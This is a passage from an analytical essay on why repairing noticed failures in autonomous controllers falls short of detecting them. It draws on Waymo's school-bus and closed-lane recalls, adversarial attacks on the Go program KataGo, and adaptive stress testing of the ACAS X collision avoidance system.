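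Austin's letter gives a rough lower bound on the number of incidents after 17 November. Of the district's 19 violations, 14 happened before Waymo's assurance of 5 November 2025. If NHTSA's count includes those 14, at least 15 incidents must have happened after 17 November, because most of the incidents it counted came after that date. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but the Austin figure matches the district's count from a year earlier, so it probably leaves out most later violations.

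Most of the incidents, fifteen of them, happened after the repair, but their weekly rate could still be much lower than before. The repair was finished only about nine weeks after the faulty release was widely installed, whereas nearly a year passed between the repair and the query. By then people were also looking for such incidents, which tends to raise the number reported. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

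The repair probably removed the fault it targeted, since Waymo understood the mechanism and changed it directly, but the cars still passed stopped buses. NHTSA now has to find out how many of the later incidents share the remote agent's error and how many have causes that nobody has identified yet.

### Work zones in Phoenix and San Francisco

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, the cars had by then carried employees and other guests on freeways for more than a year, and Waymo had tested them over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads.

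The first failures listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) came five months later. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned work zones, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added "operational mitigations", including better awareness of freeway closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction lanes. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it could identify and address the root causes.

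Its explanation in the recall report was that the cars were giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". That "and/or" joins two faults that need different repairs. Many motion planners assign a cost to each possible path and choose the cheapest. Waymo did not describe its planner in the report, so the following is only an illustration. Let $p$ be the probability that the software gives to a lane being closed, $C$ the cost of driving in a closed lane, and $h$ the cost of staying close to some other hazard, such as a lorry cutting in. The car moves into the closed lane if

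$$p\,C < h$$

With $C = 1{,}000$ and $h = 50$, the car drives into the lane whenever $p$ is below 0.05. Raising $C$ to 10,000 lowers the threshold to 0.005, which helps a car that noticed the cones but gave them too little weight. A car that failed to recognise the cones, and so puts $p$ at 0.001, still drives in. Raising $C$ to a million would stop that car too, but it would also keep a car beside a dangerous lorry when the software was 99.99 per cent sure that the next lane was open.

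Waymo's repair addressed both possibilities. The new software recognises work zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned work zones and to let remote agents help more if a car enters one anyway. The January school-bus event is a reason not to rely too much on remote help.

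Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The report NHTSA received on 17 June already contained the "and/or", and Waymo kept it in the amended version of 2 July. The company did not say that it had determined by then how much each fault contributed.

### Eleven more closed-lane events

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes federal filing 26E086, which lists the next events. Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November.

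Waymo made another repair between the second and third rounds. On 6 November it updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Days later, three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

The sources disagree on when the three cars entered US Route 101, and the date determines whether the entries are evidence about the update. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates them to 5 November, the day before the update. The filing, as Rivers reports it, dates them to 9 November. A report of 17 November by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED places them in the previous week, which fits the 9th. The later date is therefore more likely, and it would mean the update failed to prevent three entries within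 three days of its release.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's explanation that Waymo cars kept entering active work zones despite the corrective actions taken after 18 May. A separate incident on Interstate 280 also contributed to the decision. A Waymo car there briefly used the shoulder as it tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

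Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts the California halt as the company's second halt to freeway rides there that year. The state's restriction will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

On 19 November, Waymo filed the recall of 4,488 cars over closed lanes and stopped freeway driving as an interim remedy. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions one report that gives 3,871 cars, which is the figure from June. Waymo filed the other recall the same day over intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand, and it had already installed new software to address the problem.

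The June repair may have worked on the faults it addressed, even though more failures followed in the autumn. The June recall covered only cars with the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, whereas the November recall covers cars with the fifth and sixth. Waymo may also have changed the software between the two recalls, as it did before the school-bus failures. The final remedy is still in development, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether the autumn events share a cause with those in May.

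A quiet period after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. Fourteen weeks passed between Waymo's return to freeways and the first of the autumn events. But Waymo had also driven the public on freeways for about five months before the first listed event in April, so a fourteen-week gap was possible even without a repair. The events were also clustered, with all 13 in April and May falling on three dates. Cars of the same generation run much the same policy, so a single confusing closure can cause a failure in each car that reaches it, and a few months without such a closure can look like a successful repair.

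### The case for Waymo

Waymo found the first school-bus event itself, through field monitoring. Such evidence is hard to match in simulation, because the cars encounter real buses, cones and drivers, and a fleet of thousands encounters rare situations sooner than a small test fleet. But members of the public are present when the failure happens.

Repairs were also fast. Waymo updated 3,067 cars for school buses in twelve days and 3,871 cars for work zones in thirteen. It responded to flooding even faster. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept driving. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo began using weather controls and map changes that same day to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood.

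That measure, like the freeway halt, shrinks the operating domain and leaves the policy unchanged. It is very useful in an emergency because it works without anyone knowing the cause of the failure. But a month without flooded cars under the restriction is not evidence of how the policy would handle a flood, which will matter again when the restriction ends.

In June, Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving and notified state and federal regulators. The restrictions in April and May came within a day or two of the failures that prompted them.

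It reported no collisions in the school-bus events before the recall, nor in the eleven closed-lane events. This counts for something, as the rest of the driving system was still working and could brake for a pedestrian. Statistically, though, it is weak evidence. If none of 19 passes of a school bus leads to a collision, and the passes are independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on the risk per pass is

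$$1 - 0.05^{1/19} \approx 0.15$$

The true risk is surely far below 15 per cent, but we know this from how people and cars behave around buses. There were too few events for the absence of collisions to show it.

Waymo's strongest argument is its overall crash record. The company says its involvement in serious crashes is 95 per cent below that of human drivers, a figure that Rivers cites. Human drivers also perform poorly at bus stops, and five of them passed the same bus that the Waymo car passed on 12 January. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, the Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers improperly pass buses.

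Waymo's cars may crash much less than people do and still handle stopped school buses badly. A crash rate is an average over all driving, most of which involves no school bus, and a car that passes a loading bus without hitting anyone adds no crash to it. The crash rate is the right figure for deciding whether robotaxis make roads safer overall, but it is a poor way to find unanticipated failures, because a fault in a rare situation hardly changes it until somebody gets hurt.

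### What Waymo has not disclosed

Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field blank in its school-bus, flooding and work-zone reports. It explained the school-bus mechanism fairly clearly elsewhere in the report, but did not say which parts of the software were learned. The part that predicts other road users' intentions may well be a neural network, since such predictions are hard to write as rules. The courtesy feature could be a hand-written rule, a learned preference or some of each. Whether a feature is written or learned affects its repair, because engineers can determine the effect of reordering two written rules by reading them, but cannot determine the effect of retraining a network that way.

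The reports also don't describe the tests that Waymo ran before each release. For the hotfix, Waymo mentioned only "successful validation". Nor do the reports show whether the tests for the August release included a stopped school bus. If they did not, they could not have revealed the fault. If they did, the cars must have behaved correctly in the tested versions of the scene, and the fault depended on some detail that those versions lacked.

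Waymo traced the school-bus fault to a particular release, so running the same scenes through the old and new software could in principle have exposed it. But the work-zone recall covers systems produced since March 2022, and Waymo did not name a release that introduced that fault. If the fault was always there, both the old and new software would drive between the cones, so comparing them would not reveal it.

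The most important missing figure is how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus or a closed lane and behaved correctly. No national rule requires operators to report even how many miles they drive. Suppose the number of school bus violations stayed the same after November 2025. The repair would have coincided with a 90 per cent fall in the violation rate if the fleet's encounters with stopped buses had grown tenfold, but with no improvement if encounters had stayed constant.

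## Why does fixing what one notices not amount to detection?

Waymo usually repaired its cars within weeks of noticing a fault, and the cars still went on passing school buses and entering closed lanes. Some of this may be peculiar to Waymo's software. But there is also a general argument that no team can find a controller's failures just by repairing the ones that come to its attention:

1. People notice failures that happen often and look odd, and they miss many of the others.
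2. A repair may stop the failures people saw without stopping others that have the same cause.
3. Any change to the controller can create new failures.
4. A list of repairs has no denominator. It does not record how often the controller could have failed or how closely anyone was watching, so it gives no idea of how much people missed.

Arithmetic alone shows the limits of noticing failures and of a bare list of repairs. Experiments on Go-playing programs give strong evidence that repairs miss part of a class of failures, but the evidence that repairs create new failures is weaker.

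### How much a team gains by repairing what it sees

Suppose failures of class $i$ occur at random at a rate of $r_i$ per hour, and the team repairs each class perfectly the first time it occurs. The chance that a class has not yet occurred after $T$ hours is $e^{-r_i T}$, so the expected failure rate that remains is

$$R(T) = \sum_i r_i\, e^{-r_i T}$$

A controller might have 10 common classes of failure, each occurring at a rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour, and 1,000 rare ones, each at $10^{-6}$. The two groups contribute equally to the total rate of $2 \times 10^{-3}$, or one failure every 500 hours. After 100,000 hours, the common classes are almost certainly gone and the total rate has fallen to about $9.0 \times 10^{-4}$. After 200,000 hours, it is still $8.2 \times 10^{-4}$.

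The team makes about 105 repairs in the first 100,000 hours, and the ten that deal with common classes account for nearly all the improvement. It makes another 86 in the second 100,000 hours, which reduce the failure rate by only a tenth. Reducing the rate to $10^{-4}$ would take 2.3 million hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would drive that many hours in about two months, but the same problem then returns with classes a thousand times rarer.

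Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University has been making this point about self-driving cars since 2018. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, asked what a billion miles of road testing would achieve, which by his estimate is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. He compared two cars that both start with one unsafe surprise per million miles:

| | Car with few kinds of surprise | Car with many kinds of surprise |
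|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All of them, about ten times each | About 1 per cent |
| Miles per surprise after repairs | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |

The 22 billion figure comes from the formula above, because Koopman himself said only that with luck all the bugs would be fixed. The last figure is Koopman's. Engineers working on the second car would make about a thousand repairs and improve it by 1 per cent.

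*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on an internet forum, concludes that "long tails cannot be handled by iterative improvement". A long tail is a large number of cases that are individually rare but matter in total. The claim is too general, because iterative improvement works almost perfectly for Koopman's first car. It fails when the operating time is short compared with $1/r_i$ for most of the remaining risk, and a team rarely knows in advance whether that is the case.

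Koopman was cautious about this at first. His slide on the distribution of real-world surprises had a question mark in its title, and his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that a heavy tail "could" defeat a process of driving, failing and fixing. He is now more confident, and writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and realised that there are too many rare cases to catch them all. His main evidence is that robotaxi companies now rely on remote staff for situations the software can't handle. This is reasonable evidence of a long tail, but nobody outside the companies has measured the rates needed to determine how long it is.

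### Failures that nobody recognises

The formula assumes that somebody notices every failure. Let $d_i$ be the chance that people recognise a failure of class $i$ when it happens. Then

$$R(T) = \sum_i r_i\, e^{-d_i r_i T}$$

A common class from the example above takes 10,000 hours on average to be noticed if $d_i = 1$, and 100,000 hours if $d_i = 0.1$. If $d_i = 0$, it is never noticed and so never fixed, and it contributes as much to the failure rate as a hundred rare classes. So a failure can be very frequent and still persist, like the waist fault in Bora's humanoid, which did not show up in the logged statistics.

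The rate of *noticed* failures is $\sum_i d_i r_i\, e^{-d_i r_i T}$, which falls towards zero whatever happens to the classes that nobody recognises. We would expect recorded incidents to decline if the controller were getting safer, but also if the team had repaired everything it knew how to recognise and the other faults remained.

Simulation alone does not remove this problem. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, point out that random simulated runs mostly reproduce near-normal behaviour, and that a failure may not recur often enough to reveal the extent of its class. Testers often respond by steering the simulation towards the failures they expect. This produces more failures, but Lipkis and Agogino warn that it can prevent testers from discovering unknown ones.

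### Attacking a repaired Go program

The board game Go is unusually well suited to testing repairs, because a loss is easy to recognise and researchers can train a new opponent against every repaired version. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, an open-source program, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any person. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions.

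Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's weights. The attacker started from random weights and played stronger versions of KataGo as its results improved.

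The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It was trained with 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then wrote a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the same attacker.

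Repeating the training against the repaired program produced a new attacker that exploited a different weakness. The attacker induced KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It did just as well against KataGo without the passing rule, so the repair had not created the weakness.

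This attacker plays badly in general and loses to amateurs. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it without computer assistance to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

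KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. The ring is easy to recognise once it is on the board, but normal opponents rarely play in a way that produces it, so years of heavy use did not reveal the problem.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against this version. The retrained attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

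### Three defences and the attackers that followed

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether three more thorough repairs would hold. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. For the second, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each repaired system.

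| Defended program | New attacker's method | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
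| After nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last share is so high because the researchers trained the transformer only briefly.

All these repairs worked well against attacks the defender had trained on. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the two attacks on the December version to KataGo's training data. The gift attack's success rate fell from 91 per cent to zero in 200 games, and the ring attack's fell from 65 per cent to 3 per cent. But Tseng and colleagues trained an older ring attacker for another 293 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), and it won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 positions. An engineer who saw only the results against the original two attacks would probably have considered the problem fixed.

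The successful attacks differ in the size of the ring, its place on the board and the stones inside it. A person would see them as one weakness with one remedy that even a beginner can learn, which is to capture the stones inside the ring first. Some evidence suggests that they also share a cause inside the network. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal signals on a ring and on a nearly identical position without one, and found that the signals diverged in a few places in one layer. Training against the ring attack mainly changed the signals in those same places. Yet training against one sort of ring did not reliably work against others.

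A partial repair also makes the remaining failures in a class harder to notice. If a class of failures occurs at $10^{-4}$ per hour and a patch prevents 90 per cent of them, the average wait for the next failure rises from 10,000 hours to 100,000, and the repair looks complete until then.

I would not apply these win rates to robotaxis. An attacker brings about the fatal position in nearly every game, however rare it is in normal play, whereas other road users do not usually try to make a car fail. Narrowing a weakness may therefore help a lot on the road. The defences also increased the resources an attack required. After the nine rounds, the program lost 81 per cent of games to the long-ring attacker at 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

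Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a secure program. Their main obstacle was finding the attacks, which in this experiment took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

### Later attempts

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this reduced the probability of a successful ring attack from 70 to 24 per cent. The improvement came from a better design rather than from examples of the attack. But the games came from an existing attacker, and KataGo's earlier repairs did even better on that kind of test before somebody trained a new attacker.

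KataGo has since adopted transformers too, and a September 2026 update on its training site describes the training as fast and healthy. The 78 per cent in the table is a good reason not to assume that the change has removed the ring weakness. Players think that strong programs can still be beaten this way. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, a champion who once lost to AlphaGo, said on a livestream that people can now win by playing like an idiot, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. He did not say which programs or versions he meant, so this is weak evidence about the newest ones.

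Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a population of different opponents, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that tried this in a fighting game. Two such methods produced players that were harder to exploit, but a newly trained attacker still won more than half its games against each of them, and people could beat them fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in the video game StarCraft II, retraining the defenders against fixed attackers stopped working once the attackers were retrained and their number changed.

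Outside games, Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises the same objection to having a team search for catastrophic inputs and then training the model until those inputs are harmless. Users may later try inputs the team never considered.

### Whether repairs create new failures

They can, as can any other change, such as the release that brought Waymo's school-bus fault. How often this happens is much less clear.

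The gift attack probably exploits a weakness that KataGo had all along. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and cannot take one back as it predicted, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack worked against a version with a year of training on ring positions and mostly failed against older versions, which made that training look like the cause. However, the developer found that older networks also misjudged these positions. The attack probably failed against them because the attacker had specialised in one version.

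The evidence is better for a more ordinary drawback, a loss of playing strength. After the nine rounds of repair, the program lost 66 per cent of its games against the original version when both examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues had knowingly accepted some loss of strength. A team that tested the program only against the known attacks would have seen improvement and missed this loss.

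In the model, a repair that introduces a common failure does limited harm if people can recognise the failure, because they will find it after about 10,000 hours. A repair that replaces one rare class of failure with another gains nothing, but it would still appear in the log as a success. Koopman adds that retraining may fail to remove even the fault it targets. He speculates that this is a particular problem for systems in which one network does everything from camera image to steering.

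### Repairs without a denominator

A second controller might start with 105 common failure classes, each occurring at a rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour, and no rare ones. After 100,000 hours, its team has almost certainly repaired them all. The controller from the earlier example has also had about 105 repairs by then, but its remaining failure rate is nearly 2,000 times higher.

The dates and operating hours of the repairs would help to tell the two controllers apart. Nearly all of the second controller's repairs would fall in the first 50,000 hours, while the other's would continue after that. This works only if people watch equally closely throughout, because repairs also become rare when staff get bored, reviewers move to another project, or everybody gets used to an odd behaviour and stops reporting it.

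The Go results are informative because they can be used to calculate a failure rate. The researchers know how many games each attacker played, and a computer scored every game, including those in which nothing unusual seemed to happen.

### The case for noticing

Better tools won't necessarily replace noticing, because people can recognise that something is wrong when no rule covers it. Physicists objected to the tokamak controller's use of the wrong coils, although the reward did not penalise it. In Go, an amateur can see that the ring is in danger while KataGo still puts its own chance of winning at 99 per cent. Koopman similarly notes that drivers often sense that something isn't right and slow down before they understand what it is.

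Incidents also come from real operation, where frequent failures tend to appear first, so the early repairs are usually the most valuable. A team working from a list of imagined failures could easily spend a year on scenarios that never happen.

Aviation is the best precedent for fixing problems as they are noticed. Accident investigators reconstruct crashes in detail, and regulators can then require changes to every aircraft of the same type. Koopman accepts that people in early aviation fixed problems as they saw them, but he argues that flying would never have become as safe as it is if people had waited for crashes. He credits proactive work, industry standards and independent checks. He gives no figures, and it is hard to say how much each contributed, but studying accidents surely helped a great deal.

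I think aviation is much better evidence for learning from incidents than for ad hoc discovery. A crash is almost impossible to overlook, so $d_i$ is close to 1. Investigators pool the experience of many airlines, which makes $T$ far larger than any one company's flying hours. They also look for the cause, so the repair is more likely to cover the whole class of failures. A company that fixes what somebody happens to notice has none of these advantages. Even in aviation, this process can prevent a kind of accident only after the first one has happened.

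### Making it systematic

The cheapest addition is a record of exposure, such as the count of stopped school buses that is missing from Waymo's recall reports.

After an incident, the team should also look for other failures of the same kind. For a school bus, that means varying the street, the light, the position of the stop arm and the remote assistant's answer. The team then has to look for new failures in the *repaired* controller, as Tseng and colleagues did, because every version of KataGo in their study would have passed a replay of the old ones. It should also test ordinary performance, which would reveal a decline like the one that followed the nine rounds.

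Finally, somebody has to look at runs that seem normal. Suppose reviewers watch a random 1 per cent of all driving and recognise every failure they see. Then $d_i$ is at least 0.01 for every class, including those that would otherwise go unnoticed. (Planted failures would show how many failures real reviewers miss.) With 4,000 cars driving ten hours a day, a class that occurs at $10^{-4}$ per hour would be found after 25 days on average. For a class at $10^{-6}$, the average wait is almost seven years, so the team also needs a way to make rare failures happen sooner.

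## How can a search find failure scenarios nobody listed?

Engineers can find rare failures faster in a simulator by letting a program choose the conditions of each run. The program measures how close the controller came to failing, adjusts conditions such as traffic, wind or sensor noise, and tries again. Engineers don't have to think of the scenario beforehand, but they do have to supply the simulator, a failure criterion that a computer can apply, and a list of the conditions the program may vary. The search can find combinations of those conditions that nobody listed, but it can't vary a condition that is missing from the list.

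### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks, which differ in how much the testers want to know. As before, $f(x) \notin \psi$ means that a run with disturbances $x$ breaks the safety property, and $p(x)$ is how probable those disturbances are in real operation.

1. *Falsification* means finding any failure at all, that is, any $x$ with $f(x) \notin \psi$.
2. *Most-likely failure analysis* means finding the failure with the largest $p(x)$.
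3. *Failure probability estimation* means calculating how often failures occur when disturbances arise at their natural rates.

Falsification alone can produce useless answers. For example, an oncoming lorry can always swerve into the car's lane at the last moment, and no braking policy will prevent the crash. The second task screens out such cases, and the third helps a company decide whether to release the controller.

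Testers could in principle do all three by simulating random disturbances (*Monte Carlo* simulation). But a failure with a probability of one in a billion per run takes about a billion runs to appear once.

### Measuring how close a run came to failing

Pass/fail results alone give a search almost no guidance, because nearly every run passes. A *robustness score* helps by measuring the margin by which each run passed or failed. It is positive if the run was safe, negative if it failed, and close to zero if it only just passed or failed.

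Engineers can calculate the score directly from a formally written criterion. For the rule that keeps two aircraft 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically, with $d_h$ and $d_v$ as the two distances in feet, the score is

$$\rho = \min_t\, \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big)$$

The score uses the maximum because either distance is enough to keep the aircraft apart, and the minimum to pick out the worst moment of the run. Suppose that at the worst moment of one run the aircraft are 700 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet vertically. The margins are 200 and −40, so the score is 200. In another run they are 300 and 130 feet apart, which gives a score of 30. The program should search near the second run next because its score is lower.

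The score can also mislead a search. If the aircraft never get closer than 3,000 feet horizontally, the score is at least 2,500, and bringing their altitudes together doesn't improve it. The program can't tell from the score that altitude matters until the aircraft are almost close enough horizontally to count as a failure. Corso and colleagues suggest putting the variables on a common scale, but this requires knowing the range of each variable, which engineers may not know.

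### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) turns the search for the most likely failure into a reinforcement learning problem. The learner is an adversary that controls the environment, and the controller under test stays fixed.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give a simple example. A driverless car is 35 metres from a crosswalk and travelling at 11.2 metres per second, while a pedestrian walks towards the road. Each time step goes as follows:

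1. The adversary chooses how the pedestrian moves and how wrong the car's sensors are.
2. The simulator applies these choices, and the car responds to its faulty measurements.
3. The simulator reports how probable the disturbances were and whether the car has hit the pedestrian.
4. The adversary receives a reward and uses it to choose better disturbances in later runs.

The reward for disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$ has three cases:

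$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the *miss distance*, such as the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. The miss distance helps early runs get closer to a collision. If the bonus is large enough, any collision scores higher than any miss, so once the adversary finds a collision, it can improve its total only by making the collision more likely. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failure has the highest total.

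This reward favours many small disturbances over one large one. Suppose the pedestrian's speed varies randomly at each step, following a bell curve, and a collision requires a total change of four standard deviations. A single change of that size lowers the run's log-probability by 8. Four changes of one standard deviation each lower it by only 2 in total, so that run is about 400 times as likely. Human testers tend to imagine a single dramatic event, so a search with this reward usefully complements their work.

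A collision found this way may not be the car's fault, because the adversary can walk the pedestrian into the side of the car. Corso and colleagues describe penalising the adversary for breaking traffic rules as one remedy.

Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. The bound applies to each failure separately, so ten thousand kinds of failure that are each slightly less likely could still add up to a large risk. It also holds only if the search found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle on one that is only the most likely among similar failures.

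### Near-collisions in ACAS X

The best-documented use of the method is on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or level off. Its predecessor, TCAS, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the designers of ACAS X instead assigned penalties to collisions and alerts, and a computer worked backwards from the moment of collision to find the best instruction in each situation. The result is a large table of numbers. This table is a fitted policy, although the computer fitted it using a mathematical model of flight rather than trial and error.

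Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of the system while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing it. They drew the starting positions of two aircraft from a statistical model of American air traffic, based on radar records, and let the adversary control how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. Pilots always obeyed instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one.

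The researchers received ACAS X as compiled software whose internal state they could not access, so they could not save an encounter halfway through and try several continuations. They solved this by having the adversary choose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator, one for each second of flight. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so replaying the first 20 returns the simulation to its state after 20 seconds.

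The adversary chose the seeds by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree of the options it has tried. At each second it picks the seed with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward after choosing that seed, $n$ is how often it has chosen the seed, and $N$ is how often it has reached this point in the encounter. The second term gives neglected seeds another chance. New seeds join the tree gradually, so that the program tries each one often enough to judge it. In the two-aircraft tests, each search simulated 2,000 encounters of up to 50 seconds.

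Of 100 searches with two aircraft, 18 found a near-collision. Random simulation from the same starting positions, with the same computing time, found none. With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches found one. These percentages are not failure rates, because the aircraft started in positions likely to lead to trouble and the adversary was designed to make things worse. For the other 82 two-aircraft searches, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

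| What led to the near-collision | Assessment by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots responded, so one of them began its climb from below the other | Usually one factor among several |
| One aircraft turned sharply while the other descended fast | Very unlikely in operation |
| A pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction, then obeyed it | Rare, and ACAS X resolves most such cases |
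| An aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another | Earlier alerts would help but would also increase the number of alerts |
| Three aircraft exchanged conflicting messages, and all received an instruction to fly at the same vertical rate | Very rare but important, and developers were already working on it |

The most interesting failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and one aircraft in each pair sends the other an instruction not to climb or not to descend. An aircraft that receives contradictory instructions from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In this case, all three received contradictory instructions, so none of them moved out of the way.

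When Lee and colleagues reported this, the developers told them it was a known issue that the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both addressing. So the search's most important find was not an unanticipated failure. The find is still good evidence for the method, because the search recovered a real design flaw without being directed to it, much as a log scan might recover a planted failure. But one recovered flaw isn't enough to estimate a miss rate.

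For the other near-collisions, Lee and colleagues mostly recommended weighing the risk against the drawbacks of more alerts. They gave their results to the development team but do not describe any change to ACAS X prompted by a previously unknown failure.

### Failures that the old system did not have

Lee and colleagues also adapted the method to compare two systems. The adversary runs both in parallel with the same seeds and is rewarded when only one fails. A team could use this after every software update to look for failures the update introduced. A similar comparison might have exposed Waymo's school-bus fault before release, if the simulator had included a loading school bus and a rule about staying stopped for it.

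The researchers searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and kept the ten best results from each. In 28 of these results, from 10 different encounters, ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS did not. The reverse search found 39 results, from 22 encounters, in which only TCAS had a near-collision.

ACAS X is clearly safer than TCAS overall. In almost six million randomly simulated encounters, it had 1.7 near-collisions per 10,000, compared with 2.2 for TCAS. It tends to alert pilots later, which avoids many unnecessary alarms. But some of the new near-collisions happened because a late alert left too little time when an aircraft was climbing or descending fast. This is firmer evidence than the Go experiments that an improvement can introduce new failures, although all the examples were rare in operation.

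### What other tests contributed

Search was one of many tests of ACAS X. Katz and colleagues describe a 15-month cycle in which the designers simulated encounters, adjusted the system and simulated again. Random simulation gave them the overall collision risk, and formal methods can prove properties of a collision avoidance system under stated assumptions. Adaptive stress testing showed them specific ways the system could still fail.

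Two major flight tests of ACAS X, with 279 scripted encounters, identified several performance problems and gave the designers pilots' opinions of the alerts. Airline pilots then used the system in ordinary operations for nine months, which showed that the traffic alerts and the software that tracks other aircraft needed changes.

The search was poorly placed to find these problems. Its simulator gave ACAS X noiseless sensor readings, so it could not have revealed a tracker that copes badly with noise. Its only criterion was the near-collision, so an annoying alert did not count as a failure. (Failures that no criterion covers need different methods.)

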